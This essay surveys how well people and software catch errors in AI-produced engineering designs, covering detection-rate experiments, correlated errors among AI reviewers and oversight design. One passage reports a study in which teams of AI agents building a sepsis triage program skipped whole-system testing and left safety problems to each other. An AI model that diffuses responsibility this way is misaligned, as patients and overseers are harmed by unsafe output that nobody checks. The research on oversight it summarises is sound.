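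Ben Green argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that if people supervise algorithms badly, a law requiring supervision can make things worse. If an agency wants to use an algorithm that critics consider unreliable, a rule that a person must oversee each decision seems to answer the critics, so the agency goes ahead. If the overseer cannot catch the algorithm's errors, the rule has legitimized a flawed system without making it safer, and the public is falsely assured that someone is catching the errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, cite Green for the warning that oversight can create an "illusion of control", and add that the overseer may become a scapegoat.

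A building department could reason the same way, accepting that an AI design tool makes mistakes but approving its use because a licensed engineer will seal the drawings. The engineer's review justifies that approval only if engineers find the mistakes. The comparison with Green's case is imperfect because engineers had to review and seal designs long before AI, so the duty wasn't created to justify a new tool. Removing the engineer would also leave the tool's flaws in place and let through any mistakes the engineer would have caught. Green's argument is stronger as a point about the burden of proof, which is that anyone who defends a tool because a person will check its work should have evidence that people find the kinds of errors it makes.

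### What a reviewer needs

Many researchers who accept most of this criticism want to repair oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) starts from four conditions that Sterz and colleagues hold are each necessary, and together sufficient, for effective oversight. Overseers need the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which someone exhausted or drunk lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly.

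Gaube and colleagues developed their framework from a 2025 seminar of researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. The framework covers slow, high-stakes decisions as well as urgent ones, so it can apply to design review, although their trial cases were hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They break monitoring into three steps, in which the overseer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly.

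Few would dispute that reviewers need to understand a design, but the experiments show that simply giving them the information can do little to help. The students in the 1999 experiment had all the readings they needed. Explanations from the AI system do not always help either. Gaube and colleagues cite work on personnel selection in which explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect AI advice.

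The case for giving reviewers the power to intervene rests on sound reasoning, since finding an error achieves nothing if the reviewer can't get it corrected. Licensed engineers formally have that power, but Gaube and colleagues also ask whether using it is feasible, given the effort, delay, expense and damage to reputations. An engineer who spots the wrong floor load on the day the steel arrives can still reject the beam, but doing so causes much more delay and expense than it would have a month earlier.

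Gaube and colleagues treat review time as part of how an organisation arranges the work. The vigilance experiments are a good reason to avoid long stretches of passive watching, but they don't show how many hours a firm should allow for reviewing a bridge design. Gaube and colleagues also warn against productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly. A reviewer who gains by approving designs will plausibly look less hard for reasons to reject them, but how much pay or the threat of blame changes checking has to be tested in experiments on accountability.

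The evidence on work design comes from people's experience of overseeing AI. Faas and colleagues held workshops with twelve experienced graders, all students or researchers in computer science or psychology. Each had twenty minutes to oversee an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the marks, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Later they favoured checking a selection, such as answers with full or zero marks, or those of students who might have failed because of a marking error. Some proposed checking whatever was easiest. Several felt bored, tired or useless.

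Bainbridge described a similar result from 1980, in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. In engineering, though, checkers are sometimes meant to repeat the work. The Design Manual for Roads and Bridges requires them to carry out their own analysis. A client might pay for that on a major bridge, but not on every beam in an office block.

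Faas and colleagues combined what the graders told them with a theory of job satisfaction to produce twelve considerations for designing an oversight interface. One is to collect borderline cases in one place, so that overseers can see where their work matters. Another is to consider how buttons affect overseers' idea of their role. For example, an interface with a button to change a mark but none to accept it could discourage them from regrading everything. That would suit exams better than buildings, where an engineer has to approve the design explicitly. The workshops produced opinions and paper prototypes but didn't measure detection rates, so they offer ideas for better review without evidence that the ideas work.

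The same is true of the template that Gaube and colleagues provide for planning oversight. When they applied it to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. A designer and a checker could easily do that too. Finding this risk before a project starts is useful, but it doesn't show that overseers who use the template will catch more errors.

### Changing the machine and the order of the work

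Some of the more concrete proposals change the software. Bainbridge argued that if people have to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods they can understand and work at a pace they can follow, even if that is less efficient. A design agent might stop after setting the loads, and again after choosing the structural layout, instead of delivering a complete building frame in three minutes. Luo and colleagues' system already stops to show the user its loads. However, confirming this preview could become a reflex, like filling in the log.

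Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools that deliberately add friction. A *reflection machine* prompts users to think about their decision, for instance by asking where the figure of 2 kilonewtons per square metre came from. A *defeater* gives them a reason to doubt the machine's output, such as a note that the brief describes a file store. A question might be enough for a reviewer who has not looked at the brief, but one who has seen the conflict and deferred to the software needs a reason to stop deferring. The case for these tools rests partly on the moral argument that people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise their own judgement. One practical difficulty is that a tool that can detect the conflict between the load and the brief could simply report an error, while one that can't is limited to general questions, which reviewers may learn to click through.

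Asking engineers for an estimate before they see the machine's answer avoids some of this difficulty. A reviewer who has worked from the brief and written down 216 kilonewton-metres will notice when the software gives 144. The estimate is something like the pilot's independent instrument, and making it also gives the reviewer practice. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it. The same concern applies to training with deliberate failures, unless trainees know the failures are part of an exercise.

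Bainbridge thought automatic alarms had to watch for rare faults, and she did not expect any rearrangement of the job to make people good at it. For the file store, an alarm could compare each floor load in the model with the room's use in the brief, as consistently on the thousandth design as on the first. Somebody would still have to notice if the alarm stopped working, and Bainbridge thought an operator who had seen it work well for years would be bad at noticing.

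## The view that tests and independent software should do the checking

If people are bad at watching machines, one answer is to have software and physical tests check every design instead. The main argument for this is that software can keep up with agents, which work so quickly that a reviewer who reads everything they produce either holds up the project or starts to skim.

Some programmers already leave the checking to software. In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, author of the programming manual *Clean Code*, wrote that he no longer read any of the code his agents produced. He relied on automated tests, quality metrics and mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether the tests catch them. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, notes that Martin has since backed away from some of this. Seemann's first reaction was to ask how anyone could know that unread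 code was correct, but reading code never caught every defect either. Automated checking only has to miss fewer defects than people do, and Seemann doesn't claim that it does so yet.

There is good evidence that machines can find large numbers of errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a 2025 contest in which DARPA, the US defence research agency, barred all human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws (86%), plus 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source code, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

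Drawings may soon need checking on a similar scale. *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the best models could produce only crude technical drawings in the spring of 2026. Gallagher, who has a background in architecture, tested 13 models and found that by autumn the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, could draw permit-quality sets for simple buildings with some skilled guidance.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

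Mathematics offers an impressive example of mechanical checking. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). It was written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line per second without sleeping would need about 197 days to finish it. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

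Lean's core is a small program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it. People still have to confirm that the theorem proved is the one they wanted. This is a small job for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have agreed for generations on what it states, which is that every zero of a certain function, apart from a known set of "trivial" ones, has a real part of exactly 1/2.

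A building has no such statement, and even a bracket rarely has one. The requirement "It must hold the pump" leaves out how much the pump vibrates, how hot the room gets and whether a fitter will stand on the bracket. Tan separates two properties that a check needs. The checker must be *sound*, meaning it never passes a design that breaks the written requirement, and the requirement must be *faithful*, meaning it captures what the engineer or client needs. Lean's checks establish soundness to a very high standard, but no program can establish faithfulness by itself, because the documents don't record everything the engineer or client needs.

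### How each check works and what it misses

A rule checker extracts facts from a design, such as a beam's span, section and load, and selects the rules that apply. It then calculates the quantity each rule limits and compares it with the limit. For the file store beam, it takes the office load from the model, finds that the section can carry the resulting moment, and reports a pass.

How well a checker works depends a lot on what it does when a fact is missing. Mushkani, Bérard and Koseki (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents*, built one that reports a failure if any fact breaks the rule, "missing information" if it cannot find a required fact, and "uncertain" if a fact is unclear. It reports a pass only when it has verified every required fact. A rule that required the room's use from the brief would therefore keep the beam from passing if the program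 couldn't find that use, but only if somebody had thought to write the rule.

Checks on circuit boards have the same gap, as Dumont, Herbert and colleagues (2026) explain in *DRCY*. Standard electrical checks find unconnected pins and short circuits, and layout checks find copper tracks that are too narrow or too close together. These checks can confirm that a chip's reset pin connects to something, but not that it connects to the circuit its datasheet specifies.

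More elaborate rules can narrow the gap. *PCBSchemaGen* (2026) compared a rule-based verifier with a senior circuit-board designer, who judged 300 machine-generated schematics without seeing the verifier's results. The two sets of results agreed closely at all three levels of the test (Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was above 0.8). The designer judged each circuit against the written task, so the experiment couldn't show whether either the designer or the verifier would detect a task that asked for the wrong circuit.

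An engineer can analyze the same structure with a second program that uses different code, then compare the support forces, moments and deflections. A mismatch can expose a fault such as the wrong steel properties that CROSS warned about. If both programs read the same faulty exported model, however, they will calculate the same wrong moment. In Tan's wing-spar study, a separate program confirmed that all 21 solver input files had complete loads and supports before the solver could run. That kind of check catches a missing load, but whether it catches a load with the wrong value depends on where it gets the correct value for comparison.

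A successful run is weak evidence that an analysis uses the right model. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested AI-written simulations of mechanical systems. On average across the eight best open-weight language models, the simulation failed to run in 9.9% of tasks and ran but gave wrong results in another 17.1%, often because of physical errors that are hard to spot. Checking only for failed runs would therefore have caught little more than a third of the bad simulations (9.9 out of 27.0).

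A formal verifier takes a requirement in logical form and tries to prove that it holds in every case it covers, or to find a case where it fails. For the beam, the requirement might be that the moment stays below the section's capacity at every point along the span, for every stored load from zero to some maximum. A proof is a much stronger result than an ordinary analysis, which covers only the cases someone chose to run. But if the engineer set the maximum load too low, at 2 kilonewtons per square metre, the floor is still too weak even though the proof is valid.

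Physical tests can reveal bad welds, weak steel or a mistake in the theory, because they show how far a real beam sags under load, whatever the programs predicted. The tester still has to decide how much weight to use. If the calculation wrongly assumed the load of an office floor, for example, a tester who copies its figure will repeat the mistake.

Checking a design against the brief can reveal a wrong load, but not that the brief itself is out of date. The tenant may now want mobile shelving that weighs far more than filing cabinets. Or the engineer may have entered another project's postcode, so that every program uses the snow load of a town 300 kilometres away. The rule checker, the second analysis and the formal proof would all pass the design in either case. Software could catch the wrong postcode if someone had set it up to compare the postcode with the site plan, but somebody would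 have to ask the tenant to learn about the shelving.

### When aviation lets engineers rely on a tool

Commercial aviation has formal rules on when developers may use a tool's output without verifying it. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, a tool must be qualified if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. DO-330, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, describes how to qualify such a tool, and the US Federal Aviation Administration recognises it.

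How much evidence the developer needs depends on what the tool could get wrong and how dangerous a failure of the aircraft's software would be. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft, so for the most critical software it needs TQL-1, the strictest of five qualification levels. A testing tool can only miss an existing error, so for the same software it normally needs TQL-5, the lightest level. It needs TQL-4 if the developer uses its results to justify dropping some other check.

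To qualify a tool, the developer specifies what it must do in its intended setting, tests it against that specification and controls which version people use. The stricter levels also require evidence of how the tool's makers designed and built it. It would be very hard to qualify a language model at TQL-1, the strictest level, because nobody can trace its behaviour to written requirements in the usual way and its vendor may replace it within months.

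The rules waive qualification for a generator if the developer verifies everything it produces, so the firm can put its effort into the checker. Tan's study followed this pattern, though without formal qualification. Before an AI system wrote the wing-spar program, Tan ran the geometry checker on 32 cases, including deliberately altered versions of a good part that it had to reject. It made the expected decision every time. Ordinary building-design software is generally not covered by comparable rules, so an engineer who relies on it has to judge how much testing is enough.

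### What a second check adds

Suppose a design contains 100 errors, and two checks would each catch 70% of them on their own. The first check leaves 30 errors. If the second is fully independent, it catches 70% of the 30, and 9 remain. If it catches only 30% of them, 21 remain. The second check still helps, but more than twice as many errors reach the building as a firm that assumed independence would expect.

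This can happen even if the checkers never communicate. Suppose 75 of the errors are easy and each check misses 10% of them, while the other 25 are hard and each check misses 90%. Each check then misses 30 errors, 7.5 easy and 22.5 hard. Both checks miss 0.75 easy errors (75 × 0.1 × 0.1) and 20.25 hard ones (25 × 0.9 × 0.9), which again leaves 21 undetected.

Ghanem uses a general version of this result, which goes back to a model by Eckhardt and Lee. The probability that an error escapes two checks is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance between them, which measures how much they tend to miss the same errors. Here that is 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.21. When one system reviews another's work, Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the designer's own errors by its miss rate on errors that someone else planted. A result of 1 means the two are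 independent. A reviewer that missed 20% of planted errors but 50% of the designer's would score 2.5.

Decades ago, Knight and Leveson had 27 people or teams write the same program independently, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written versions and a million test inputs. On average, a single version failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote among three versions failed on 131. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on fewer than one input in the million, hundreds of times fewer than it did. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous.

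Combining different kinds of checks can do much better. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. A rule-based checker caught 71% and a majority vote of AI judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, about the 96% expected if they missed errors independently (1 − 0.29 × 0.13). The benchmark's own grader caught 91%, but it passed all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. The study covers medicine, not engineering, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Still, it is the best evidence here that a firm gains more from pairing rules with an AI reviewer than from adding another copy of either.

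### One AI checking another

The evidence supports IStructE's advice against checking a design with a tool built on the same model the designer used, but a model from another company may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models tend to agree more on their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. These results come from multiple-choice tests, which offer only a few wrong answers, so models may share fewer errors on open-ended design work.

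*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) reports some small experiments with planted bugs that suggest which errors AI reviewers share. Claude found all five textbook programming bugs every time. Zietsman then gave four reviewers, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, code that broke industry-specific rules. One function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. Google's reviewer caught this in all five runs, and the other three missed it every time. Claude stated that the swapped figures were the correct rule. All four missed a violation of a medical coding rule in every run.

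Tests written from the specification caught every bug, but the comparison is unfair because Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were. An earlier round is more informative. The comments in the code had accidentally stated the industry rule, so the AI reviewer could compare the code with it, and Zietsman had to remove them to find out what the reviewer would miss without them. For the file store, this suggests giving an AI reviewer the brief as well as the model, because a floor load of 2 kilonewtons per square metre is reasonable without the brief.

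The same arithmetic applies to people. As an illustration, an engineer who works from the brief might catch 70% of the errors that an AI system's own checks missed. If the engineer first reads an explanation of why the loads are suitable for an office, that rate could fall to 30%, and the share of errors left would rise from 9% to 21%. Ghanem argues more generally that someone who reads the machine's conclusion before forming a view is no longer independent of it. This is another reason for engineers to make their own estimate first.

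### How well AI reviewers find errors in drawings

For *AEC-Bench* (2026), Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues had experts plant errors in real construction documents and gave AI agents 196 tasks of the kind that reviewers do. In one set, agents had to notice when a note pointed at the wrong part of a drawing. They scored 100% when the text alone revealed the error, but 5% when they had to follow the line from the note to the object. Only two drawings were of the first kind and ten of the second, with four models tested on each. The agents did worst at checking suppliers' documents against the specification, where the best average score was 23 out of 100 and they reported many problems that weren't there. Most of the researchers work for Nomic, which sells document tools for this industry, so the improvement they report from adding Nomic's tools is a vendor's claim.

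Mushkani and colleagues tested four newer models, two each from OpenAI and Google, on 40 tasks from the same collection, and tested the two Google models on another 120. Depending on the set-up, the models passed 41% to 52% of the documents that experts had marked as defective and failed 28% to 42% of those that met the requirement. The models sometimes gave the correct verdict without finding the error. In one task, they gave the correct verdict in 18 of 20 attempts but identified the faulty cross-reference in only seven.

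Asking the models again helped little, because they usually repeated their answers, right or wrong. Among the answers that came up at least four times in five, between 43% and 80% were wrong. This is a problem for any product that treats agreement between runs as a sign of reliability. Dumont and colleagues' circuit reviewer, for instance, gives more weight to findings shared by several runs of the same model, although it also re-examines findings from a single run.

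These results probably understate what the best systems could do in December 2026. Mushkani and colleagues limited each model to four images and twelve extracts of text, and AI systems' drawing skills improved sharply over the summer. Neither experiment tested engineers on the same documents, so neither shows whether the AI systems did worse than people.

Vendors make more optimistic claims. CoLab, which sells a tool that checks drawings, reports a survey of 250 engineering leaders at large manufacturers in *74% of Engineering Leaders Say AI Already Outperforms Humans*. The 74% figure measures what those leaders believe. Dumont and colleagues, who work for the company that sells DRCY, write that it reviews a typical ten-page schematic in under 20 minutes and that large hardware firms use it, but they give no detection or false alarm rate.

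### When each agent leaves the problem to another

A firm might have some agents produce a design and others review it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether such teams behave as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in the scenario if the program missed it. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

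Each team had a project manager and eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's programs caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or its results on another task.

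Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to notice that it would miss sick patients and to try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. The link was weaker in the news task.

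Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether the coders reviewed each other, each had a dedicated reviewer or the manager reviewed everything. Instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system also made little difference. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification first and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. This arrangement is close to the licensing boards' idea of responsible charge.

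The study covers only Claude models, and it measures how agents trade safety against cost, not how many errors they find. But a design team could easily fail in the same way. For example, an agent that sizes connections might notice that a file store has been assigned an office load and leave the error for the agent that handles loads.

### Who chooses the tests

An obvious objection is that somebody has to decide what to test. Seemann observes that the most common mistake in test-driven programming is leaving out a test. Ghanem accepts that software can supply much of the independence that human reviewers used to provide, but argues that people must keep authority over the specification, because every automatic check assumes it is correct. People must also be able to stop the process, and they remain accountable for the result.

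Tan also warns that if engineers review only what they think the software doesn't cover, nobody will check the things they wrongly assume it covers. An engineer who sees "loads: pass" may assume that the program compared the floor loads with the brief, when it only confirmed that the loads were combined correctly.

Supporters of automatic checking can accept most of this and still have the stronger case. The floor loads for an office block might fit on one page, while the calculations that depend on them fill hundreds. Software can also help to check that page. In the study of mechanical simulations, the best proprietary model exposed roughly as many human errors in the benchmark's tasks and reference answers as it made itself on the easier levels. An AI reviewer could point out that the brief describes a file store while the load list describes an office, and the engineer could then find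 out which the client wants. The engineer would have much less to read, but would still have to catch any wrong number on that page that the software missed.

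## How many errors engineers find when they check designs

In one experiment, engineers who spent at least half an hour checking some calculations found about 80% of the errors in them. In another, only one engineer in 27 noticed a mistake hidden in a computer model. An AI reviewer, or an engineer reviewing AI work, should be judged against figures like these rather than against a perfect score. Few such figures exist, and most of those for calculations come from a single Australian research programme in the 1980s.

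### Checking another engineer's calculations

Stewart and Melchers studied self-checks, independent checks and overview checks separately, sometimes with different kinds of participants. For independent checks, practising structural engineers reviewed wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame. The researchers had planted several errors in the calculations, including wrong arithmetic, misread tables and code clauses, miscopied figures, and loads in the wrong direction.

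The share of errors that checkers found depended heavily on how long they spent. *The Role of Human Error in Design, Construction, and Reliability of Marine Structures* (1994), a review that the engineer Robert Bea wrote for the Ship Structure Committee, a group of American and Canadian maritime agencies, gives a detection rate of about 80% for checkers who spent 30 to 40 minutes. Stewart and Melchers described the relation between time and detection with an S-shaped curve, like those psychologists use for learning. Checkers find few errors at first, while they work out what the designer was trying to do. They find many more as they go through the steps one by one, and after that they find fewer and fewer with each extra minute.

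The curve would differ for another task, so 30 to 40 minutes isn't a general rule. But its shape suggests that halving the time for a check can more than halve the number of errors found, because the checker may have to stop soon after understanding the design.

Independent checkers found large errors more often than small ones, but they found only 60% to 80% of errors with a magnitude of 200% (a figure two or three times too big, depending on the definition of magnitude). The bending moment in the file store example was a third too low, so on this evidence a checker would be less likely to notice it than the largest errors in the survey.

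People also made the most mistakes on loads in the first place. The programme's error rates were about 1.3% for looking up a number in a table and 1.5% for interpreting a code, but 10% for the direction of a load, 13% for load coefficients and 42% for combining loads. The last figure is 5 out of 12, rounded, so the sample may have been tiny. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that checkers should spend more time on loads than on arithmetic.

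Checkers had much more trouble finding errors of omission, which in this research means steps that the designer left out. The Ship Structure Committee review puts the detection rate for them at less than a tenth of the rate for steps done wrongly. At that ratio, checkers who found 80% of the wrong steps would find fewer than 8% of the missing ones. This result is less certain than the others because the surveys mainly addressed steps done wrongly, but it is plausible. A checker can see a wrong number on the page, but will notice that a snow load is missing only by knowing that it should be there.

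### Checking one's own work, and checking at a glance

Stewart and Melchers reported the opposite pattern for self-checking, based on undergraduates' exam answers. Students rechecking their own work found small errors more often than large ones. They corrected slips in calculation but seldom doubted a decision once they had made it, so misunderstandings and oversights remained.

Mistaking the file store for an office is a misunderstanding of this kind. But students under exam conditions differ from engineers at work in many ways, so the contrast with the independent checks may be partly due to who took part. This evidence doesn't show that professional designers always miss their biggest errors.

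In a study of overview checks, 105 practising engineers judged whether each of 11 simply supported beams was undersized, correct or oversized, without detailed calculations. Each beam had a different arrangement of loads. *Decision model for overview checking of engineering designs* concludes that experience made no difference to how well engineers recognised a safe design. More experienced engineers were better at choosing economical designs, because they could tell when a safe beam was bigger than necessary.

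This result gives little support to the licensing boards' experience requirements, though the task may have been too easy to show what experience adds, since any graduate has seen a simply supported beam. Experience may matter more for structures few graduates have seen, such as a stadium roof. Studies of real failures disagree about how much inexperience matters. According to the Ship Structure Committee review, a 1980 analysis identified it as a major contributor, while a 1977 analysis found that it mattered very little compared with other causes.

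### What researchers have only simulated

Researchers have simulated designers who make mistakes and checkers who catch some of them to estimate how checking affects safety, because they can't put errors into real buildings to see which collapse.

Stewart and Melchers modelled how checking a design affects the reliability of a steel rafter. Checks with detection rates between 60% and 90% improved reliability the most, and two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures due to human error. At those rates, two independent checks would leave between 1% and 16% of the errors. However, the model assumed these detection rates, and its results were not observed in practice.

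Stewart (1992), in *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design*, modelled the eleven steps of designing a concrete beam. He took the error rates mostly from surveys, including one of engineering students doing calculations and one of professional engineers reading charts. Whenever a result looked unreasonable, the simulated designer repeated earlier steps.

These corrections reduced the average number of errors per design from about 0.28 to 0.08. They removed more than 90% of the errors in the longest calculations, where a slipped decimal point can produce an absurd answer, but only about 30% of the errors in reading values from tables, because someone who reads the wrong row usually gets a believable number. For a 10-metre beam, the remaining errors still made failure about five times as likely as in a design without errors.

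The simulated designer had an advantage over a real one because its beam depths were checked against the correct depth, which a real designer doesn't know. A depth counted as reasonable if it was within 50% of the correct one. A load or moment that is wrong by a third, like the one for the file store, could easily pass such a loose test. The simulation was also based on the assumption that designers notice their large errors, but the students had been worse at finding large errors than small ones.

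*Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering* (de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri, 2014) later modelled the effects of self-checking and supervision. In the model, the share of designs without errors rose from 78% with no checks to 85% when designers checked their own work, and to 89% when a superior checked it too. For a single beam and an experienced designer, adding the superior's check cut the probability of failure from 0.52% to 0.10%. Replacing an inexperienced designer with an experienced one hardly changed the probability of failure. De Haan and colleagues warn that the model's error rates are subjective and that only comparisons within the model are meaningful.

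Models can also help a firm decide how much checking to pay for. *Optimization of Structural Design Checking* (1989) found that the best choice for a steel rafter was a thorough self-check and an overview check, plus one independent check if a failure would be catastrophic. This supports the British practice of requiring checkers to be more independent for more important structures. However, the recommendation depends on the detection rates used in the model, and the rates for self-checking came from students.

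### A hidden mistake in a catapult simulation

A checker can go through calculations line by line, but can see a mistake inside a computer model only through the model's results. *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models* (Savoie and Frey, 2012) tested whether engineers would notice such a mistake. The 54 participants worked at Draper Laboratory, an American non-profit that does a lot of space and defence work. Most had graduate degrees, and the median experience was 12 years.

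Each engineer used a simulation to adjust a small catapult so that its ball would land 2.44 metres away. They could choose between two settings for each of seven variables, including the launch angle, the number of rubber bands and the metal of the throwing arm. Savoie and Frey had swapped the masses of the two arms, so the aluminium arm had the mass of the lighter magnesium one. The choice of arm had the third-largest effect on the distance. Savoie and Frey told the engineers to treat the simulation as if it had come from a colleague and they were running it for the first time, and did not mention a mistake.

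Half of the engineers changed one setting at a time and kept each change only if it improved the result. The other half followed a *fractional factorial design*, a standard statistical plan that estimates the effects of all seven settings from eight runs. Any two of these runs differ in four settings. After the first run, both groups had to predict each result before seeing it. At the end, Savoie and Frey asked whether the results had seemed reasonable and, if not, which setting was the problem.

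Fourteen of the 27 engineers who changed one setting at a time identified the arm, compared with one of the 27 who followed the statistical plan. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 7,700 experiments.

Savoie and Frey attribute the gap to how people compare a result with what they expect. An engineer who changes only the arm can reason that a heavier arm should throw the ball less far, and will be suspicious if the ball goes further. After four changes, the engineer has to estimate four effects and add them. If each effect is equally likely to lengthen or shorten the throw, all four will act in the same direction only one time in eight. Otherwise the engineer also has to judge which effects are larger.

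Video recordings support this explanation. Two raters judged whether each engineer looked surprised by a result. Engineers who changed one setting at a time looked surprised at 85% of results when the mistake affected their comparison and 40% when it did not. For those who followed the statistical plan, the figures were 48% and 42%, so their surprise was almost useless as a sign of the mistake.

Knowledge helped too. Engineers who could predict beforehand how each setting would affect the throw were more likely to find the mistake. But an engineer using the statistical plan would have needed a knowledge score more than two standard deviations above average to make up for the harder procedure.

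Savoie and Frey could not rule out other explanations. The statistical plan may have made the results seem authoritative, tired people out, or made them wait so long for the overall effects that they forgot what they had expected. The experiment also covered only one mistake in one model at one company. Everyone worked alone, and a team might do better. But Savoie and Frey asked for predictions partly to keep people from becoming complacent. Few employers do that, so ordinary users of a simulation might find fewer mistakes than these engineers did.

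An optimiser makes this kind of comparison harder because it can change every bar of a truss from one candidate to the next, and the engineer may see only the winning design. Savoie and Frey didn't test optimisers, and reviewing one finished truss is a different job from following eight runs, so their result of 1 in 27 can't be used to predict how engineers would do in that case. But an engineer who can't predict how one truss should differ from another has no obvious way to notice that the model got the difference wrong.

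Their advice for complicated sets of runs would work here too. An engineer can start from a case they understand, change as little as possible, predict what should happen and run the model again. For example, thickening one bar of the optimiser's truss should normally make the truss sag less. This will expose some faults in how the model responds, but it won't reveal every wrong input. Doubling the span of the file store beam quadruples the moment whether the stored load is 2 or 5 kilonewtons per square metre, so the model would behave as the engineer expected even if the load were wrong.

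### Two structures whose engineers trusted the computer

On January 18, 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under snow, a few hours after about 5,000 people had left a basketball game. The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars, and its engineers had relied on a computer analysis. Lev Zetlin Associates, the firm that investigated for the city, concluded that the analysis had treated the top bars as firmly braced at their midpoints, although the braces along the edges of the roof did not hold them firmly there.

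A slender bar in compression buckles at a load of π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section and L is the distance between the points that hold it in place. If the brace at the midpoint doesn't work, L doubles and the bar can carry only a quarter of the load. An engineer could have found the problem by comparing the drawing of each type of joint with the assumptions about it in the computer model.

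During construction, the roof also sagged about twice as much as the computer had predicted. When inspectors reported this, the engineers replied that some difference between theory and practice was to be expected. Other investigators blamed a faulty weld or the twisting of the bars for starting the collapse, but the measured sag should have prompted the engineers to recheck the model in any case. Unlike Savoie and Frey's engineers, who had trouble noticing that a result was wrong, the Hartford engineers knew of the discrepancy and explained it away.

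Sleipner A was an offshore platform with a hollow concrete base, designed to stand on the seabed off Norway. In August 1991, before adding the deck, its builders tested the base by lowering it in a fjord near Stavanger to 97.5 metres, the deepest it was ever meant to go. The people on board heard a bang and then running water. The pumps could not keep up, and the order to abandon the platform came about eight minutes later. Everyone got off before the base sank and imploded. The Ship Structure Committee review estimates the total cost at more than $1 billion.

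The engineers had used *finite element analysis*, in which a program divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces in each. The round cells of the base left small three-sided spaces, called tricells, where they met. The mesh of pieces there was too coarse and some of the pieces were skewed, so the program underestimated the shear forces in the tricell walls by 47%. Shear is the force that tends to slide one part of a wall past the next. The designers therefore put in too little steel to resist it. They also made some of the steel bars at the joints too short, but the analysis did not cause that error.

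An engineer could have exposed the wrong forces with pencil and paper, without knowing anything about the mesh. Water pushes evenly on the wall, so the supports at its two ends must each carry half the load. In round numbers, if the pressure is 650 kilonewtons per square metre and the wall is 4 metres wide, the water exerts 2,600 kilonewtons on each metre of the wall's height, and each support must carry about 1,300. A program that was 47% too low would report about 690.

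Sleipner A was the twelfth platform of its kind. According to the review, its builders had cut back on detailed and overview checking because the design was well established and time and money were short. Similar joints had failed on earlier platforms, but some of the people who had dealt with those problems did not work on Sleipner A. The hours spent on verification and checking rose by 400% for the replacement, which was in place two years after the accident.

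### Whether a second checker helps

People often respond to a missed error by adding another checker. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, an article by the safety consultancy Human Reliability, describes a workplace that reportedly ended up with seven checks of the same thing. The checks all took place together, so each person could presume that somebody else was checking properly.

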